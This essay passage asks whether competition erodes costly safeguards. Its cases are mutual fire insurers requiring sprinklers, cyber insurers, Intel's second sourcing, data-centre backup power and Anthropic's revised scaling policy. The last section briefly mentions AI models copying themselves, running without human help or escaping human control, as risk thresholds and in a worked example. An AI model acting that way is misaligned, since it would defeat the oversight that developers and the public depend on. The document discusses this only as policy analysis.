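At first the founders could judge applicants from personal knowledge. As membership spread, the mutuals needed a more formal system, and by the late 1870s they had a joint division that inspected factories and drew plans of them. Atkinson replaced roughly yearly visits with quarterly ones. He cancelled policies on mills whose owners would not or could not bring them up to standard.

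Atkinson also listed the causes of past fires and found that many began with broken lanterns. His inspectors found no safe lantern in use in the mills, and it took five years to develop a good cheap one. An inquiry into machine oils, some of which gave off flammable vapour, led to safer oils that were also cheaper. Several members told him that over two years they had saved more on oil than they paid for insurance. Once owners know that a precaution saves money, they don't need an insurer to make them keep it, but no single mill had compared the oils.

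### How sprinklers became a condition

An automatic sprinkler is a valve on a water pipe under the ceiling, held shut by solder that melts in the heat of a fire. In FM's account, the factory mutuals championed the sprinkler when it appeared in 1874. Atkinson, however, remembered that sprinklers had attracted little attention when he took over in 1878, and that some of his fellow insurers were sceptical and two were firmly opposed. Mills were getting larger and their machines faster, and he told his colleagues that the mutual system would break down unless sprinklers became a condition of insurance, "cost what it might". The mills finished more than half of the installation work in ten years and the rest in twenty.

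Sprinklers cost about $1 for every $100 of property, and pumps, pipes and hydrants up to $1.50 more. Atkinson expected full protection to reduce average annual fire losses from 16.5 cents per $100 insured to 10 cents or less. At 10 cents, the sprinklers alone would take about 15 years to pay for themselves in avoided damage, longer than many owners would wait. He thought avoiding a halt in production might be worth even more to owners than avoiding the damage.

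The mutuals' dividends offered a much quicker return. In 1878 the Boston company collected about 85 cents per $100 insured. If losses took 16.5 cents of that and expenses, say, 20 cents, a mutual could return about 48 cents a year to its members. Some stock companies, which belong to outside shareholders, covered part of the largest mills at the same rate but paid the mills no dividend. A mill that lost its mutual membership by refusing sprinklers would therefore lose about 48 cents per $100 every year, so installing them would pay off in about two years.

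The company could also reduce its cover until an owner finished the work. It renewed one group of policies on condition that the owner extended the sprinklers to the weaving and engine rooms, and meanwhile took a much smaller share of the risk than usual. The mills burned down about six weeks before the work was due to finish. This was the largest single loss the mutuals had ever suffered, but the Boston company bore only a limited share of it.

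Hoses and pumps were less reliable than sprinklers because people had to know how to use them. At one mill, an untrained crew disabled the whole apparatus while trying to start it, and the fire cost the Boston company almost $123,000. Atkinson considered a drilled mill fire brigade one of the most vital safeguards and one of the hardest to secure. Makers of worthless hose advised owners to hang it up just to satisfy the insurance inspectors, and many owners outside the mutuals did.

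### What the loss figures can prove

Over fifty years the Boston company recorded 1,927 fires. Of these, 1,797 cost it less than $5,000 each and together made up about 5% of its losses. The other 130 fires caused the rest, so even a long run of good years at one mill was weak evidence that it was safe. An insurer covering hundreds of mills could learn from the pattern much sooner than any one owner.

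The low average loss is weaker evidence that the insurer made mills safer, because careful owners had the most to gain by joining, and the company rejected poor applicants and expelled members who fell short. Its losses would have been lower than other insurers' even if its inspectors had changed nothing. Atkinson said he needed to be as sure of a mill's managers as of its buildings. He also ran the company and wrote partly to persuade others to adopt its methods.

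Changes within one kind of factory are more persuasive. Paper mills had suffered losses far above the average, partly because of the long hollow roofs over their machines. The mutuals raised their rates, told owners to rebuild or leave, and set up a special company with paper makers among its directors. Over the next ten years, the Boston company had no loss above $5,000 on any paper mill. Some of that improvement could have come from dropping the worst mills, and ten years is a short time for judging how often rare fires happen, but many owners did change how they built.

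The mutuals got members to keep these precautions without a law. By 1900 they insured about $1 billion of property, roughly 4% of the fire risks that American insurers covered. FM now insures about one in three Fortune 1000-size companies. The mutuals are a counterexample to the claim that costly precautions disappear unless a rule binds every competitor. However, the insurance contract had much the same effect as a rule, because mill owners had to keep the sprinklers to keep the cheap insurance.

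Other insurers eventually made similar demands. *Standard storehouse*, an 1897 specification sheet from the Factory Insurance Association, included sprinklers among the conditions for the lowest rates on cotton storehouses. Atkinson, who had once described ordinary fire insurance as betting that bad risks would not burn, acknowledged that stock companies had recently begun to instruct owners, with excellent results.

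### When insurers undercut each other

Competition had weakened ordinary fire insurers too. The historian Dalit Baranoff explains that by the 1860s, national companies competed in hundreds of towns, which forced them to base premiums on recent costs. Those premiums were too low to cover a fire that might destroy a city once or twice in a generation. A company that charged enough to cover such a fire would have lost customers to one that ignored the risk, and in most years the cheaper company would have looked just as sound.

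In 1866, 75 insurers formed a national board to set uniform rates, but renewed competition had ended the attempt by 1870. In 1871, fire destroyed much of Chicago and bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers that did business there. Policyholders received only about 40% of what the companies owed them. A fire in Boston bankrupted another 32 insurers in 1872.

From the 1880s, boards of local agents managed to fix prices in cities across the country. An agent who undercut the others risked being shut out, since large buildings needed cover from many companies at once. The boards also inspected property, and some charged more for defects such as missing fire doors and less for improvements. Insurers paid 90% of the claims when much of Baltimore's business district burned in 1904, and about the same share after the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906. Higher prices were probably not the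 only reason they could pay, because companies had also learned to spread their risks more widely.

This history fits the erosion argument closely. Price competition eroded the insurers' margin for rare disasters, voluntary restraint failed, and an agreement that could punish insurers who broke it restored the margin. Customers resented the higher prices, and by 1906, 19 states had passed laws against price-fixing by insurers. After the two great fires, states began to abandon those laws and supervise rates themselves.

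### Logins and backups

Cyber insurance pays for losses from computer attacks, including ransomware, which scrambles a company's files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. Between 2020 and 2022, after heavy ransomware losses, many cyber insurers began to insist on two precautions. One was multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. The other was a backup that an intruder on the company's network cannot reach or alter.

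A protected backup is a form of redundancy that costs money for storage and staff time. It also has to be tested, because a company that has never tried to rebuild its systems from the backup may find during an attack that files are missing or that nobody remembers the order in which to restore them.

Insurers had strong bargaining power at the time. Insurance Times (2026) quotes Carlo Ramadoro of the insurance broker Lockton as saying that rates doubled "overnight" at the turn of the decade. Cover was scarce, so a company that refused to add a second login step could not easily find another insurer.

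The market has since turned in favour of buyers. Lockton reported that cyber premiums fell by 11% in 2025 while incidents rose by 20%. If the amount of cover and the average cost of an incident had stayed the same, the price of insuring a given risk would have fallen by about a quarter. New underwriting businesses were still entering the market in early 2026. Ramadoro thought prices were near the lowest insurers could sustain, and expected claims from 2023 and 2024 to create a risk of new swings in 2027.

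Falling prices give insurers a reason to require fewer precautions, but they do not prove that insurers have done so. A client with a good backup can recover without paying a ransom, so it should cost less to insure even if attempted attacks increase. Premiums may therefore have fallen because the precautions are working, or because insurers are competing for customers, as fire insurers did before 1871. Lockton's published figures cover prices and incidents, not what insurers require. Lockton also has an interest in presenting the market as attractive, because it is a broker that advises clients to buy while cover is cheap.

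Other evidence is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that a few large insurers are investing heavily in models of cyber risk and in services that help clients prevent losses. It also explains that insurers in a young market may charge too little because each new client brings them data on losses as well as income. Trout cites 2021 research by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which found that new technology had changed insurers' behaviour very little and mostly symbolically. That research came too early to capture the full effect of the stricter demands. Comparing application forms from 2022 and 2026 would provide better evidence than prices, especially if the comparison also covered how often insurers checked the answers.

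### Whether insurers can replace regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers improve safety in general. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers could sometimes set standards better than government, because insurers collect detailed information about accidents and lose money when they misjudge risk. A shorter version for the Cato Institute argues that competition should make insurers more demanding. An insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce losses can require it, lower its premium by more than the precaution costs, and attract customers from its rivals.

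A premium can also be more flexible than a rule. If an insurer offers a discount for sprinklers, a mill that can fit them cheaply will do so, while one that would have to rebuild its roof can pay the higher premium. Insurance can even reward precautions that help strangers. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so every owner benefits a little, and insurers often gave a 20% discount to those who installed one.

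Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more doubtful. They argue that most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance encourages, rather than making people safer than they would be without insurance. They also see competition as an obstacle. As Trout relates their argument, an insurer that spends money to make a client safer may then lose that client to a rival, which can offer a lower premium because it did not pay for the work. Sprinklers, for example, stay in the building when the policy ends, so the next insurer benefits from them too.

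Both effects are real, and which one is stronger depends on who owns the insurer and how easily clients can leave. Members of a mutual insurer share the savings from each other's precautions. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, and even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. Cyber insurance mostly lacks these advantages, because many insurers sell it to all kinds of companies and attackers can invent a new method within a year. Better security at one company may also lead attackers to target another company instead.

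The measured effects are mixed too. Trout cites a study of American drivers by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman. It found that drivers who let insurers monitor them were already safer than average, as Allen's mill owners probably were, but became 30% safer still when monitored. However, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Insurance also appears to reduce harm from severe pollution accidents such as oil spills, but it may increase the number of small, frequent ones.

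Insurers can also save money without preventing any harm. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped clients keep damaging information hidden after an attack. That reduces what a court may order the client to pay, but it does not protect the next victim. Insurers also often accept the answers on an application and investigate only after a claim, and they may refuse to pay if an answer was false. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to encourage honesty. The practice has a serious drawback for fallbacks, because nobody may discover that a claimed backup doesn't exist until the company needs it.

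### Losses too large or too widely shared

Insurance works well when losses strike a few clients at a time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the one in the example, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing 80% of its revenue. If the risks are independent, about 20 firms claim in a typical year, and the premiums of the other 980 help to pay their claims. If a single cause would hit all 1,000 together, the insurer collects premiums worth 16 firms' yearly revenue each year but owes 800 firms' yearly revenue when the disaster comes. It would need fifty years of premiums to cover that, before expenses, and the disaster might come in the third year.

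In the nineteenth century, Atkinson would not offer mutual insurance in crowded city districts, because fire could spread to a careful owner's building from a dangerous neighbour's. Today, a fault in software that thousands of companies use could cause losses at many of them at once, even if they are far apart. Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude certain kinds of catastrophe, although many clients want more cover.

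Those limits reduce the reward for precautions. If the policy in the example paid no more than 40% of a year's revenue, the discount could be no more than 0.8%, which is less than the cost of the fallback. The firm would then keep the fallback only if it also counted its uninsured losses.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers largely stopped offering affordable cover for terrorism. In the early days of nuclear power, they would not cover the plants. In both cases governments intervened to get insurers to provide cover, and the insurers then put serious effort into estimating the risk. Trout describes American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. It has a monopoly on some of the cover that American law requires, so a plant cannot switch to a less strict insurer for that cover.

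Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants a similar arrangement for the few leading AI developers. The law would require them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual they jointly owned, and the insurer would have its own money at stake when it inspected them. But an insurer cannot lose more than it has, so premiums can reflect harm only up to that amount. Developers would get no discount for taking more care to limit harm beyond it.

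## Second chip suppliers and backup power demanded by customers

Customers who depend on a supplier have reason to pay for its redundancy, just as insurers reward precautions because they would otherwise pay for the loss. In the early 1980s, large computer makers were reluctant to commit to a chip that only one company made, so Intel licensed its designs to rivals. Companies that rent space in data centres expect spare generators and batteries. No general law required either precaution. Intel stopped licensing its main chips within a few years, but most data centres still have their spare equipment.

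### Why IBM wanted two makers for one chip

Early chip factories were unreliable, and a computer maker with only one supplier of microprocessors could be left with nothing to sell if that supplier ran into trouble. Buyers therefore wanted a second source, another company that pays the chip's designer a royalty for a license to make and sell the same chip. This gave buyers a more reliable supply and made sellers compete, according to *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994), a Supreme Court of California ruling on a dispute over one such arrangement.

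In 1981 IBM chose Intel's 8088, a variant of the 8086, for its first personal computer. *How Intel Got Big* (Halfhill, 2009) recounts that IBM told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers. Intel was not yet powerful enough to refuse, and IBM also acquired a 20% stake in it. The computing-history site Abort Retry Fail adds that IBM wanted a second source in the United States, because Intel's existing ones, Fujitsu and Siemens, were Japanese and German. Military buyers often demanded second sources too.

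In February 1982 Intel signed a ten-year agreement with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), another Californian chip maker. Each company could earn the right to make some of the other's products by offering its own in return. A 1984 amendment let AMD make the 8086's successors, the 80186 and 80286, for substantial royalties. Intel had its own reasons for the deal, since it hoped to make the 8086 design the industry standard and the agreement required AMD to abandon a partnership with Intel's competitor Zilog.

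Because Intel licensed its designs to competitors, it captured only 30% of 8088 sales and 65% of 80286 sales. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008), Dave House, who ran Intel's microprocessor business, recalled his frustration that Intel spent about 15% of its revenue on research to beat its competitors and then gave them the winning product.

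A second supplier protected buyers against rare interruptions, but it also lowered prices in ordinary years. So IBM had a reason to insist on one even if it thought Intel's factories would never fail.

### Why a seller might invite a rival

A second source can also benefit the original seller, because buyers may otherwise refuse to depend on that seller. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) models buyers who must spend money preparing to use a new product. Once they have spent it, a monopolist can raise its price, and buyers who foresee this may decide not to buy.

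Suppose a computer maker would earn $100 on each machine before paying for the chip. It must first spend the equivalent of $40 a machine on circuits and software that work only with that chip. The supplier, which can make the chip for $20, promises to charge $50, leaving the computer maker a profit of $10. But once the computer maker has spent the $40, the supplier could charge nearly $100 and still make the sale. The computer maker would then lose almost $40 on each machine, so a cautious one would choose a different chip from the start.

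If a licensed competitor keeps the price at $50, the computer maker can safely go ahead. The original supplier earns $30 on every chip it sells, so it does better with half the market than it would if no one bought. The competitor can arrive late, since buyers need protection only after they have spent the $40. Farrell and Gallini find that a monopolist gains from such a commitment when the buyers' preparations are expensive. When the preparations are cheap, the monopolist can typically earn as much without one.

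*Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard 1987) describes a similar problem with quality. A contract can fix a product's price but not its quality, so a single supplier might promise good quality and then save money by delivering less. Two suppliers have to compete on quality, so buyers can trust the promise and are willing to buy more. Licensing a second supplier can therefore increase the original seller's profit even if it raises the industry's production costs.

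Both articles are theoretical, but Intel's customers did face the expense that Farrell and Gallini describe. George Alexy, who marketed Intel's microprocessors, recalled that customers had written much of their software in languages specific to Intel's designs. Rewriting it for another company's chip would have been expensive.

### How Intel became the only source

Intel launched the 386 chip in October 1985 and chose to be its only supplier. The chip had cost more than $100 million to develop, twice as much as the 286, and Intel badly needed the income, since it lost $173 million in 1986. Its factories had also become more dependable. Intel planned to make the 386 at several of them, so that a fire or an earthquake at one would not stop supply. The Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor sole source decision oral history panel* (2008) calls this "internal second sourcing".

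When one company makes a chip at several factories, buyers are protected against an accident at one of them, but not against a price rise or the company's failure. Buyers accepted this weaker protection partly because they had few attractive alternatives. Six other companies already sold 32-bit processors, but the 386 was far more valuable to makers of IBM-compatible computers because it could run existing software for those machines unchanged. These makers had wanted protection from Intel because they depended on that software, which also made it hard for them to switch to another chip.

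IBM was also losing its power to insist on a second source. Other companies had begun to sell computers that ran the same software as IBM's, so Intel had more customers to choose from. One was Compaq, a young company that wanted to build a reputation and was not very worried about having a second source. Compaq released the first personal computer with a 386 in September 1986, and IBM followed in 1987.

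IBM's delay in adopting the 386 is the best evidence in this case for the erosion argument. According to Dana Krelle, who worked on the launch, IBM had a second-source arrangement for the 80286 and wanted to get more out of that chip before moving to the 386. Compaq accepted a single supplier and got ahead of IBM, whose supply was more secure. But IBM had other reasons to wait. It usually brought out a new model every three years, and a $6,000 personal computer with a 386 would have threatened its $15,000 workstations. The secure supply of the 80286 probably contributed to the delay but is unlikely to have been the main cause.

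Other chip companies then copied Intel. House said second sourcing was common before the 386 and "wasn't done anymore" afterwards. He was describing his own success, but the pattern fits the imitation Alchian expected.

### What the arbitrator found

At first, Intel's customers did not know they were losing AMD as a second source. By mid-1984, Intel had decided to accept no more products from AMD under their agreement, which would keep AMD from earning the right to make the 386. Intel hid this decision from AMD and the public for about two years. According to one internal memo, quoted in Slater (1992), *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages*, "A public sole source strategy would limit the 386 market". According to another, Intel did not need a second source, especially since everyone assumed AMD would be one.

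These memos support the economists' theory better than the licences do. Intel's managers believed that customers would buy fewer chips if they knew there would be only one supplier. Customers could see that Intel and AMD had a contract, but not that Intel had stopped trying to make it work.

AMD went to arbitration in 1987, and the hearings took 355 days over four and a half years. The arbitrator, retired judge Barton Phelps, found that Intel had failed to deal in good faith, but that the contract had not obliged Intel to accept the AMD products that would have earned AMD the 386. He also blamed AMD for waiting too long to protect itself. AMD could have started to reverse engineer the 386 (study the finished chip and design its own equivalent) when the chip became available in July 1986, but it began later and did not produce its version until March 1991.

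AMD had asked for $2.2 billion. Phelps awarded it about $15 million for breaches involving other products, and a permanent, royalty-free right to any Intel technology in its version of the 386. Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, maintained that Intel had tried to make the agreement work and that AMD had failed to deliver. The Supreme Court of California upheld the award in December 1994, but by then Intel had kept the 386 market to itself for more than five years and moved on to newer chips.

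Some customers suffered from the lack of a second source. Tech Monitor reported that Intel was rationing corrected 386 chips after early ones proved faulty. Some people in the industry believed that large customers were getting all they wanted, while smaller ones, particularly in the Far East, got none. If AMD had been licensed to make the 386, it would probably have copied the fault, but its factories could have added to the supply of corrected chips.

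Competition later restored part of what buyers had lost. AMD went on designing its own processors that could run the same software as Intel's, and Halfhill estimates that it had about 20% of the market in 2009. This alternative took much longer to develop than a chip made under licence would have. From the late 1990s, AMD's chips also no longer fitted the sockets made for Intel's, so a computer maker switching in an emergency would have needed a different circuit board.

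### Spare power in data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers with its own power and cooling equipment. If the electricity grid fails, batteries keep the computers running while generators start. Engineers use N for the number of units a site needs to carry its full load. If a site needs four generators, N+1 means it has five, and 2N means it has eight, split into two separate systems that can each carry the full load.

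One spare generator greatly reduces the risk of a power shortage. If each generator has a 2% chance of failing to start, independently of the others, a site that needs four and has only four would run short of power in about 8% of grid failures. A fifth generator cuts that to about 0.4%. A full duplicate system costs much more, but it also protects against a fault in equipment that all five generators share, such as the switch that connects them to the building. It also lets staff shut down one system for repairs while the other carries the load.

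The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of operators mostly used 2N for power equipment, up two percentage points from 2025, and another 40% used N+1. Uptime Institute sells data centre certification, training and risk assessments, so it benefits when operators value redundancy. Operators who answer its survey may also be more careful than average.

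Customers pay for the spare equipment through their rent because an interruption can lose them sales and damage their reputation. Many contracts also make the operator pay penalties if service fails, which gives it a reason to keep the equipment working. Third-party sites and services ran 46% of the surveyed companies' computing in 2026, more than the companies' own data centres for the first time, so agreements with suppliers protect a growing share of that computing.

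The share of operators that had suffered an outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 47% in 2026. Uptime credits years of investment in redundancy, monitoring and better procedures, but newer and larger sites also make up more of the sample each year. The share of operators whose worst outage cost at least $100,000 rose from 57% to 71% in one year. Only 77 operators answered that question in 2026, so part of the increase may be chance.

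Spare equipment does not prevent every failure, so a customer that pays for a second generator also needs to know whether anyone tests it. Power problems caused 56% of the most recent outages, although most operators had redundant power. In a separate Uptime survey on power-related outages, respondents most often blamed the battery systems meant to bridge a power cut, followed by transfer switches and generators. Of the operators who had an outage, 89% said better management, procedures or configuration could have prevented it.

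### Whether AI training sites have less backup

Training an AI model can take weeks or months on thousands of chips. The software regularly saves the model's state, so if the power fails, training can restart from the last save. A company that trains its own models might therefore reasonably decide that it does not need generators, unlike a bank, whose payment system cannot pause in this way.

Lawrence (2026), in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, writes that resilience has not been a high priority for OpenAI, Google, Meta and others in their race to train the best models, and that this has encouraged a belief that training sites can do without emergency power. But he expects most builders to keep emergency power. Uptime knows of very large AI sites being built with full resilience and is involved in some of them.

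Lawrence's article is an opinion piece from a company that certifies such sites, and it gives no figure for how many have reduced their backup. The 2026 survey does not report redundancy at training sites separately. It suggests only that high equipment costs and limited space may push newer sites with densely packed computers towards N+1 instead of 2N. The evidence shows that designers are considering less backup, but not that training sites generally have less.

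The financial case for backup power is closer than Lawrence implies. He argues that the computers cost so much more than the backup that going without it would lose more money than it saved. Suppose a site has $3 billion of chips that lose all their value over four years, so each idle day wastes about $2 million. Backup equipment costs $50 million and lasts 20 years, or $2.5 million a year before fuel and maintenance. It pays for itself only if it prevents more than about 29 hours of idleness a year. On a grid that fails for ten hours a year, it would cost more than it saves.

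A single month-long outage would change the result, because it would waste about $62 million. Applied Digital, which then hosted cryptocurrency mining and now builds AI data centres, lost more than $60 million of production in early 2024 during long outages at sites without redundant power. However, generators might not last through a month-long grid failure. During Spain's 2025 blackout, an Airbus data centre in Madrid ran critically short of diesel.

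Competition could still lead a developer to skip backup power, because the equipment is slow to arrive. If waiting for generators delayed the example site by a month, its chips would lose the same $62 million of value before they did any work. The developer would be certain to take that loss, while the long outage might never happen.

Most owners have other reasons to include backup. They don't know what their buildings will be used for in ten years, and a site that trains models today may later have to answer users' requests, which can't be delayed. Sites that generate their own electricity can add a spare generating unit and sell some of its output to the grid. Lawrence also expects most customers, including the largest cloud companies, to go on demanding strong guarantees.

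### When customers can insist

Customers can preserve redundancy only if they bear enough of the loss from an outage. A bank that rents space in a data centre loses business when its systems stop, so it has good reason to pay for 2N. The bank's customers are harmed too, but they have no say in the contract. *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) reports that Uptime attributes the rising cost of outages mainly to the growing number of businesses that depend, directly or indirectly, on a single site. As with the supply chains described earlier, no party to the contract has to account for all of those losses.

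Customers must also be able to check what they are paying for. A prospective tenant can visit a data centre, count the generators and ask for a certificate and test records. Intel's customers had no comparable way to check that AMD would make the 386. They could have asked for a signed licence for that chip before designing it into their computers, but Intel might have refused.

Whether a seller can refuse to provide a backup depends on how much each side needs the other. IBM could insist on a second source in 1981 because Intel wanted its order and other chips were available. Five years later, Compaq was willing to buy without a second source, and IBM could not make Intel provide one. Data-centre customers could lose bargaining power in the same way. If space is scarce, an operator that offers only N+1 can still fill its building. A single large tenant may be able to insist on more backup,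 but smaller companies may have to accept whatever is available.

Even a powerful and well-informed customer may want protection that endangers others. In July 2024, voltage fluctuations in Northern Virginia caused many data centres to disconnect from the grid almost simultaneously. The sudden drop in demand left the grid with too much electricity and nearly caused a blackout. Ireland had a similar near miss in December 2022. Disconnecting helps protect a data centre's customers, who have no reason to ask it to stay connected for the sake of other grid users. Authorities in the United States, Ireland and several other countries are therefore working on rules that will require data centres to tolerate larger voltage fluctuations and to avoid or slow such disconnections.

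## AI developers' pledges to pause and legal duties of human oversight

Data-centre customers pay for spare generators because an outage would cost them money, but few customers would pay an AI developer to delay its next model. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to delay its models anyway if they became dangerous faster than it could develop protections. It dropped that promise in February 2026, citing competition as one reason. Five months later the European Union postponed a legal duty to keep high-risk AI systems under human oversight, also partly for competitiveness.

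A pledge to pause does nothing to keep people able to work without AI, so it is not a manual fallback. But it is a retained inefficiency, and Anthropic's pledge is a fair test of the argument that competition erodes such inefficiencies. Anthropic made the pledge voluntarily, could drop it whenever its board agreed, and faced strong rivals throughout. It also published its reasons for dropping the pledge, which are better evidence of motive than a share price or the design of a door handle.

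A promise to pause costs a company little until it has to pause, unlike a spare generator, which costs money every year. The company therefore has the strongest reason to abandon the promise just before it would have to keep it. Most of the benefit of pausing would also go to people outside the company. Anthropic (2023) aimed its pledge at catastrophes that might kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than the company was worth at the time.

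### How the 2023 pledge worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If the protection was not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the model's release.

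Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute that Anthropic considered dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test would therefore reach at most about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

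To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out treating its own models as acceptable merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any other leading developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

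| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones, but must admit the danger and press the US government to act |
| February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead or all its close rivals are careful |

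### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop government-backed thieves, are now mostly recommendations to the industry. The company also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

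An appendix sets out how competitors affect its commitments:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
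- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the case central to the erosion argument, in which at least one close competitor is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. "Highly capable" is also a very high bar, since it means a model that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers.

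Anthropic later softened the wording. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in place by July 2026, says in an appendix that the company would also "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. Anthropic first added this statement in April, and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. The statement does not restore the earlier duty to pause.

### How much competition explains

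In its new policy, Anthropic calls its difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

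The erosion argument depends only on a lone pause harming the company that makes it, but Anthropic argues that such a pause could also leave everyone else less safe. Whether that is true depends partly on the kind of danger. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, three developers have equally risky models, and a pause costs each developer $4 billion. If each model adds its own 1% chance of catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control, one developer's pause saves society an average of $5 billion, so it is worth making even if the others continue. But if the danger is a 3% chance that a terrorist will use whichever model is available, a lone pause saves nothing, while a pause by all three saves an average of $15 billion and costs $12 billion.

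Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a lone pause might also persuade governments to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, doubts this. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that outsiders would probably think the company was raising a false alarm, because it would have to pause long before it could prove that its models were dangerous.

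Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons for the change, including the gap in the evidence about risk. The company turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company may be unable to achieve some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

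Karnofsky emphasizes flaws in the policy's design. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause that badly damaged the company, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think this led them to make unreasonable decisions. Still, such pressure can lead companies to follow rules that would hurt them only on paper, as Kulveit and colleagues expect will happen with laws on human oversight.

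These causes are hard to separate from competition. A monopolist would also have faced unclear thresholds and unattainable security, but it could have stopped for a few years to work on them. Karnofsky thinks a long pause might be right for Anthropic if the rest of the industry could be relied on to behave similarly. The technical problems made a pause more likely, and Anthropic was unwilling to accept one because of competition. The lack of regulation is also tied to competition, since a mandate would have bound Anthropic's rivals too.

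This is the clearest case so far of an organisation dropping a costly safeguard and citing its rivals as a reason. However, Anthropic acted on a forecast. It acknowledged that no developer had yet paused and been overtaken by careless ones, and it had not lost ground by keeping the pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was arguably in the lead when it gave up the pledge.

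Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. Its ASL-3 protections include filters that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters take work from many departments and sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers. No law required them when Anthropic introduced them, yet Anthropic found the burden reasonable and has promised to keep protections at least as strong. Some competitors built similar filters, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since 2023. Competition for a good reputation can evidently spread a moderately burdensome safeguard, though it did not preserve one that might have stopped the company's main business for years.

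### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but it had also encouraged people to rely on it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The 2024 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

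Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied their hands. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should never have published it and should answer for doing so. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

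Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it closely. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and the 2024 exception had made the pledge conditional. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a commitment it would not keep, and they value the new risk reports. But Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

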